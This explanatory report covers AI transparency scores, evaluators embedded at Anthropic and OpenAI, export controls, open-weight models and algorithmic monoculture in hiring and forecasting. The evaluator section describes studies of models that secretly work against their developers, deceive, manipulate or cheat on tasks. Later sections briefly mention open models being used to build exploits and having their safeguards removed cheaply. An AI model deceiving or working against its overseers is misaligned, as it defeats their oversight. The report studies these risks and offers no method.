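IBM scored 95, far above the other twelve companies, which averaged about 35. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney, which scored 14 each, disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, ranked in the middle. The index team suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

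In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell only to businesses scored much higher than the others, especially on data, labour and computing. In those areas, the four business-only companies averaged about five times as many points as the nine that sell partly or wholly to consumers. This may be because business customers insist on documents before they sign a contract. But the group is very small, and IBM's score would raise the group's average considerably.

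A high score shows that a company has published a lot, but its models may still be unsafe and its documents inaccurate. To check the documents, someone has to compare them with what happens inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto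 its conclusions.

METR soon used that freedom in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's own assessment of the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. Readers benefit from knowing that an informed outsider disagrees with the company on this point.

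Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible both for a company protecting its lead and for anyone worried about a race. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers cannot interpret that evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on them.

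OpenAI's programme is more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with separate tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of their terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

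| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Selected terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; limits on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
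| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Under Apollo's rule about employees, if an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

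The restriction on Transluce's work with internal models is more serious. Its staff will examine at least one such model and publish nothing about it, even though Apollo argues for embedded evaluators on the grounds that severe risks can arise during internal use. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. The agreement has some protections, since Transluce takes no payment, will list which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on the findings, but the public won't know what they were.

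Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Von Arx argued that conversations matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

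Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that access can conflict with publication, because the more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence the company will want to keep secret. Both programmes are also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI made public pledges, including one to the White House to work with independent evaluators, but they agreed the detailed terms with the organisations that would assess them. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody can veto the evaluator's report.

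### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can prevent a sale even when the developer and the customer are both willing. China and the United States both moved to tighten their controls in late 2026.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology already made public by its developers through papers or open-source releases. A German company could keep sending requests to a restricted Chinese model, but the developer might need Beijing's permission to install a private copy on the company's own computers. The rule would keep foreign customers more dependent on the developer, which could still change the terms or stop the service.

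The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. It is too early to judge how strictly the ministry will apply the rules. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The American rule applies to computing power. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This gives the US government some control over who can train a model even when the machines, their owner and the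 customer are all abroad.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas. The forecast comes from people with an interest in the rule, and Moonshot might find other chips. If the forecast is right, slower releases would also affect American deployers that build on Moonshot's models, such as Cursor, which chose Kimi K2.5.

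## How much control do open weights give deployers?

Cursor would keep what it already has if Moonshot slowed its releases. Any company with its own copy of Kimi K2.5 can keep running it regardless of what Moonshot or the Chinese or US government decides about later versions, a security that API customers lack. But the company still needs chips to run the model, and it will eventually want a better one.

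### What comes with the weights

Developers use the word "open" for different kinds of release. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a range from fully open-source models, whose developers publish code, training data and weights, to open-weight models. The table covers each part of a release separately, along with the licence and hosting.

| Part | What a deployer can do with it | What the deployer still lacks |
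|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep one version, examine it, fine-tune it and run it privately | Knowledge of what the developer trained it on |
| Code | Run the model efficiently and, with the training code, follow the developer's method | The data and computing power to repeat the training |
| Training data | Look for private records, missing languages or leaked test questions | A way to remove a flaw without more training |
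| Licence | Use, change and sell the model within the stated terms | Any promise about the terms of the next version |
| Hosting | Choose between its own machines and any company that offers the model | Free computing |

If a hospital downloads a model, its engineers can record what happens inside the network when the model gets a dose wrong, which an API normally hides. But the weights don't show which medical texts the developer trained the model on, or whether the training data included questions from the hospital's own safety test.

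Running the best open models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital would need at least 19 of them just to hold the weights.

Most deployers would rent that capacity instead, so a general shortage of chips would still affect them.

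Moonshot ran short of chips in July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Publishing the weights let other companies serve customers that Moonshot could not, which is a practical reason for a developer with few chips to give a model away.

Deployers can also train the weights further. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so another company with enough chips and skill could have tried to make its own improved version from the same weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Building a replacement for Kimi K3 would require new pretraining, which very few deployers could pay for.

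### Who publishes the models that people download?

The best long-term record of open models comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) uses the platform's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors worked at Hugging Face, which gave the team better data than outsiders had but also some stake in the platform's importance.

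Raw download counts are misleading, so the team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Old models also complicated the download counts because a lot of software downloads them automatically. One popular program for running models downloads a small old model during routine tests of its code, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The team therefore counted only downloads of models less than a year old in its main comparisons.

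| Period | Models that became popular | Shares of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2022 | Small models for classifying and searching text and images | Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% between them, and the United States over 60% |
| Late 2022 to early 2024 | Image generators, after the release of Stable Diffusion | Developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50% |
| Late 2024 to August 2025 | Larger language models, and models that produce video or several kinds of output | China had 17.1% and the United States 15.8% in the last year; DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had 14% between them |

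Stable Diffusion spread model downloads across far more developers because hobbyists could use LoRA to adapt it with little compute, often to imitate an artistic style. Downloads became less concentrated for several years, then began to concentrate again in 2025, this time around Chinese companies.

China's lead in the last period is less certain than it looks because the study doesn't assign a country to models published by individuals and international online groups, which accounted for 57.6% of that year's downloads. Of the remaining downloads, China had about 40% and the United States 37%.

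The ranking also credits whoever published the file. The group lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run on smaller computers, ranked first with 16.4%. Downloads of its compressed Qwen models therefore don't count toward China's total. Longpre and colleagues instead credited the original developer in their charts of change over time. Both methods are reasonable, but crediting the publisher shows who distributes models, while crediting the original developer shows whose pretraining people rely on.

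A year later, Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Some of the apparent rise from 17.1% may come from a different way of counting, because China's earlier share was already 40% if we exclude models not attributed to a country.

Deployers were also getting less information with the weights. Models whose developers both described and published their training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, but only 39.8% in 2025. The share of downloads going to models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%. Deployers can run these models but may not know whether they are allowed to sell the result.

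### Downloads, derivatives and actual use

According to Xu and colleagues, Hugging Face's August 2026 report counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. This is good evidence that people can modify open models and that many do. The count doesn't show much about how much work the derivatives perform, because a student's abandoned experiment and a compressed copy of someone else's experiment each count as one.

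The most heavily used derivatives may never be published. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. A company needs to download a model only once to do this, and it has no reason to publish its customised version.

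Most downloads are also of models much too small to compete with Claude or GPT. A few giant models pulled up the mean size of a downloaded model from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The median model is about one seven-thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that small are typically used for jobs such as sorting text or recognising objects in pictures.

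Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as an alternative measure because it covers a limited range of models and users, although it does count text that models have processed. They also cite an estimate that closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue in 2025, so open models can be widespread on Hugging Face and still earn very little.

### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. If the open model scores $O$ and the best publicly available closed model on day $s$ scores $C(s)$, the lag on day $t$ is

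$$L(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \geq O\}.$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

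Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score of 323. Two days later, its lag was 177 days.

Part of Kimi's lag was its developer's choice. Moonshot had sold the model through its API since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Measured by the API release, the lag was 52 days, and the wait for the weights added another 12.

The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed steadily. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Still, all three lags are hard to reconcile with the Stanford group's 2021 forecast of a large or growing gap, although the group had volunteers in mind and the developers that caught up were companies with large budgets.

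Epoch AI gets a similar result from its own index, on which open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The analysis predates Moonshot's release of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

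Government testers disagree about whether open models trail most in cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged an earlier model, GLM-5.2, similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so those results imply that it lagged by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched the same model to a February release on short cyber tasks and to one from November 2025 on long ones. It therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

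The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare for a test they have seen, even without meaning to. If so, published gaps based on public tests understate how far open models lag. They also exclude any models that closed developers have finished but not released.

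How much control open weights give a deployer depends on whether it needs the latest abilities. A model that summarises support calls well in September will still do so in December, so a three-month lag behind closed models matters very little to Airbnb for that task. A company that sells help with the hardest programming tasks may lose customers in that time. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, similarly argues that open models are permanently catching up because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

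### What a developer can take back

Meta was for years the best-known American company to publish weights. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Meta continued to offer Llama weights widely through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API without publishing the weights.

Meta can't recall the Llama files that people have already downloaded, and thousands of people can copy them for anyone who wants them. But deployers could no longer expect Meta to publish the weights of its next leading model. A business that had stayed with Llama 3.1 405B since its release would have been more than two and a half years behind by December 2026, by the same calculation that puts Kimi three months behind.

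OpenAI moved partly the other way in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence but kept its flagship models closed. A developer can be open with one product and closed with another, and can change its mind about either, depending partly on where it expects to make money.

Developers can also tighten their licences. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, found that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also cited reports that the Chinese government had considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Neither change would necessarily affect a company that downloaded an earlier version under more generous terms, but either could affect one that has planned its product around the next version.

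### The open-weights letter and the case against it

On 24 July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter defending open weights. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the letter argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition, and help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build. Some signatories had a commercial interest, since cloud companies earn money by hosting models they did not pay to train.

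Most of these claims hold up. Cursor and Airbnb made models that suit their own work, and several companies compete to host the same open model. The claim about lock-in is the weakest of the four. A deployer with the weights is free of the developer's prices and deadlines, but it can still come to depend on one model by building a complicated system around it.

The main argument against open weights is misuse. Once the weights are public, the developer can't cut off an attacker's access, and users can train away many of the model's built-in refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars.

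By autumn 2026 there was real evidence for this argument, which had previously relied on hypothetical cases. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The House report describes hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

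We can't tell from the Korean case whether the attacker would have failed without open weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July using closed models, and Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to investigate, according to Stan. A defender that can run a capable model privately doesn't have to send evidence of its weaknesses to an outside company or worry that a filter will block the analysis of malicious code.

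Nathan Lambert, who has campaigned for more open models in America, had second thoughts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) after a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He described the strain on people repairing the damage as a sign that the system was working. That may be right if they are repairing flaws faster than attackers can use them, but the strain alone is poor evidence that they are.

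According to the House report, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general sale. The developer competes with Z.ai, but this five-month gap is close to Barry's six to seven months. Defenders with early access to Mythos therefore had roughly half a year to fix the flaws it found, which is enough time for a well-run browser but probably not for old hospital equipment.

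It would make sense to delay releasing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability until defenders have had time to use it. Deployers would lose little, because most could keep using the previous version for a few months. A delay is much less useful if only American developers accept it, since the leading open models are Chinese. It should also be limited to models with particular dangerous abilities, because the letter's arguments still hold for the great majority of models, which have no such abilities.

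Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", as Krywko reported. OpenAI would find it harder to recover its training costs then, but that alone wouldn't make its customers worse off.

### American companies and Chinese models

The chairmen of the two House committees, both Republicans, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They compared the trend to the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

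DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. One of them sat inside a larger system, and DoorDash estimated that replacing it could take six months. It could drop most of the others almost immediately, IANS reported. The committees' warning about lock-in is therefore exaggerated for all but a few deeply embedded models.

The comparison with Huawei also has limits. A network operator depends on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, and may fear that the manufacturer can access the equipment remotely. Airbnb's models run on American servers, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so none could cut off a service or raise its price.

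The risk of a hidden flaw is harder to dismiss. The report argues that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Having the weights doesn't solve this, because nobody can yet work out a model's full behaviour from them. The same is true of American models, though a deployer may have better reasons to trust an American maker or may find it easier to sue one.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which seems the most useful idea for ordinary customers. People learned that Cursor's Composer 2 had a Chinese base model only because an independent developer identified it. A hospital buying a tool would want to know which models it contained,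 whichever country they came from.

None of the three companies immediately answered questions for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supported the report and told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Airbnb and DoorDash don't quite fit that description, since both had made the effort to run the models themselves.

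In August, before the report came out, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), which quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Despite the source, the warning about costs is plausible, and the chairmen themselves accept that American developers have no equivalent at the same price.

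Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, blames American laboratories for building in isolation, according to Stan. Politicians have begun to respond, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the House report. By Raschka's figures, a company that replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo in early December would lose about three months of progress and have to pay for testing and adapting the new model. Many companies could accept that, but they would then depend on Amazon to publish the next version. Amazon could stop, as Meta, another American developer, already has.

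## What happens when many decisions rest on one model?

A company that replaces Kimi with Ergo changes which developer it depends on. If thousands of companies choose the same replacement, their products may also make the same mistakes. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely related ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop.

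Monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. Employers who share a model may make worse hires as a group, and they may all reject the same applicants.

### How a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that anyone can buy. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list.

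Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models of error, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for recruiters, they rank the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm, with a factor of 2.2, does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

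| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 6.19 each, slightly less than if neither had. This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can slow everyone down even though each driver has good reason to take it.

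If two firms use the same algorithm and it wrongly ranks the weakest candidate second, the second firm to hire gets that person. A recruiter with a separate list might notice that someone better is still available. A firm that switches to the algorithm also takes better candidates away from its rival. The first to switch gains 0.20, and its rival loses 0.07. When the rival also switches, it gains only about 0.05, and the first to switch loses about 0.2. Neither firm has a reason to consider the other's loss when deciding whether to switch.

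The loss in this example is only 0.2%. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one the loss is about 4%, and in another the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains. Under some other patterns of error, sharing a list makes no difference or helps. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions in normal conditions, but not that the effect is usually large.

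Later theoretical work finds a limit to how much value is lost when firms share a hiring method. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent methods, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible. They add that the loss can be much smaller outside extreme cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that sharing doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it analyses. These results concern the quality of the people hired and don't address who goes without a job.

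### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, start from the applicant's side. They use the term outcome homogenization for the same people getting the same bad outcome from many systems. To measure it, they divide the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent:

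$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the person})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}.$$

Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three reject $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of applicants, or 8 in every 1,000. If they share one model and apply the same standard, they all reject the same 200 in every 1,000, which makes rejection by all three $0.2 / 0.008 = 25$ times as common.

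A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that many people are harmed. If each employer rejected only 5%, a shared model would produce a ratio of 400, but every employer would reject the same 50 people in 1,000, a quarter as many as before. Bommasani and colleagues chose a relative measure so that high overall accuracy could not hide the few people whom every system fails. It is best to report the number of people affected alongside the ratio.

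They then tested whether shared ingredients raise the ratio. In one experiment, they trained sets of models on US census records to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people's records. In others, each model learned from different people's records drawn from the same source. Across their experiments, sharing records generally produced more overlap in who the models failed, even where error rates were almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups can miss people whom every model gets wrong.

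Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. In one test, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch on those photographs had more overlapping failures than models built on the foundation model CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the models built on CLIP, those with only a simple classifier trained on top of CLIP's unchanged weights had more overlapping failures than the fine-tuned ones. How a deployer adapts a model can therefore matter, as well as which model it chooses. But detecting earrings and detecting necklaces are different tasks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about employers who all make the same kind of decision.

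*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined systems in actual use and found overlapping failures in several settings. Improvements to individual models mostly did not reduce them. In dermatology, the cases that human specialists got wrong explained only part of the pattern.

### Does it help to buy from several suppliers?

If different developers' models made unrelated mistakes, an industry could avoid most of this problem by buying from several developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes are related across more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs.

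When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a company added 6.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By the study's estimates, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A deployer that adds a model from a second leading developer may therefore get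 less variety than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of its list of applicants. If all 20 share one model, 75% of applicants get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. If the lists were random and independent, only 0.3% would get none. Some of the 20% who got no interview when the models differed may be unsuited to the job.

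Employers did best in the simulation when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more. An employer that chose a weaker model to avoid sharing other employers' mistakes would probably make worse hires.

Similar mistakes are a more direct problem when one model checks another. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has a second supplier's model review its draft notes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a comparable arrangement with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. The Gemma model's errors resembled the larger Qwen model's errors more than the smaller Qwen model's did, and using Gemma as the auditor did not reduce shared errors. The largest improvement from adding a second stage, 10 percentage points, came where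 errors overlapped least, and the smallest, 3 points, came where they overlapped most. The study tested only six arrangements, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result in programming. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs written by 12 models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The hospital would still gain something from a second model, but it should first run both on its own old notes and count the mistakes they share.

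### How much of the agreement is meaningful?

Kim and colleagues' figure for chance assumes that every wrong answer is equally tempting. Suppose instead that a question has three wrong answers, and that a mistaken model chooses one of them 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two models that choose independently will then agree

$$0.75^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 59\%$$

of the time, almost exactly the figure for Helm.

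Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a general version of this criticism in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors, so the paper partly revises his own results. The three researchers reanalyzed both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from exam design in which the probability of a correct answer depends on both the question's difficulty and the answerer's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

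Their next experiment makes that reassuring result harder to trust. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, even though they probably share designs and training methods. If every model in a sample fails a question, the method counts the question as hard, so a sample of similar models can look free of monoculture. The similarity became visible when they added other companies' models, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models had all failed.

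Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to choose and justify which causes of agreement they treat as normal. For HELM, the team could not tell whether any monoculture remained. In the Hugging Face data, models clustered in ways that seemed to reflect their developers more than their abilities, so the team concluded that some monoculture existed.

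The same difficulty affects the hiring ratio. Suppose 10% of applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires. Each employer rejects all of them and, independently, one in nine of the others, so each still rejects 20% of applicants. About 10.1% of applicants are rejected by all three employers, which gives a ratio of 12.7 even though the employers share no model.

Agreement on hard cases can harm people. A résumé with an unusual career history may be hard for every model to assess, and the applicant still gets no interview. The cause of the agreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Changing supplier can help if one developer's models have a particular weakness, but not if the résumé is hard for every available model.

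### Do people's decisions become more alike?

Similar models can have different effects depending on how people use them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for their influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. By the standard formula, averaging $n$ equally good forecasters with correlation $\rho$ is worth as much as averaging

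$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For these three models that comes to about 1.2, close to Spiro's own figure of 1.3.

This probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

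Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but once their movement towards the eventual outcome was accounted for, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and had been much more accurate than any of the models. Less experienced people might be more inclined to copy a model's answer.

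Programmers' work has changed more visibly. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Many of the programs set a random seed, a number that lets other people reproduce a program's random choices. The seed's value hardly matters, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novels. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

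Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts also became more alike. The overall approaches did not clearly converge, and contestants used as wide a range of machine learning algorithms as before. Burtch thinks this is because programmers choose the algorithm themselves and leave the details to an AI assistant. But by one of his two measures, approaches were somewhat more similar in competitions with more signs of AI use. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed, which may help explain why approaches stayed varied. If Burtch's explanation is right, approaches should start to converge when people ask an agent to solve the whole problem.

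Competition for limited supplies can also make decisions diverge. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models choose carriers. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. The models may not diversify on their own. The paper cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing would have earned them more, whereas people adjusted.

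### Does a shared model shut more people out?

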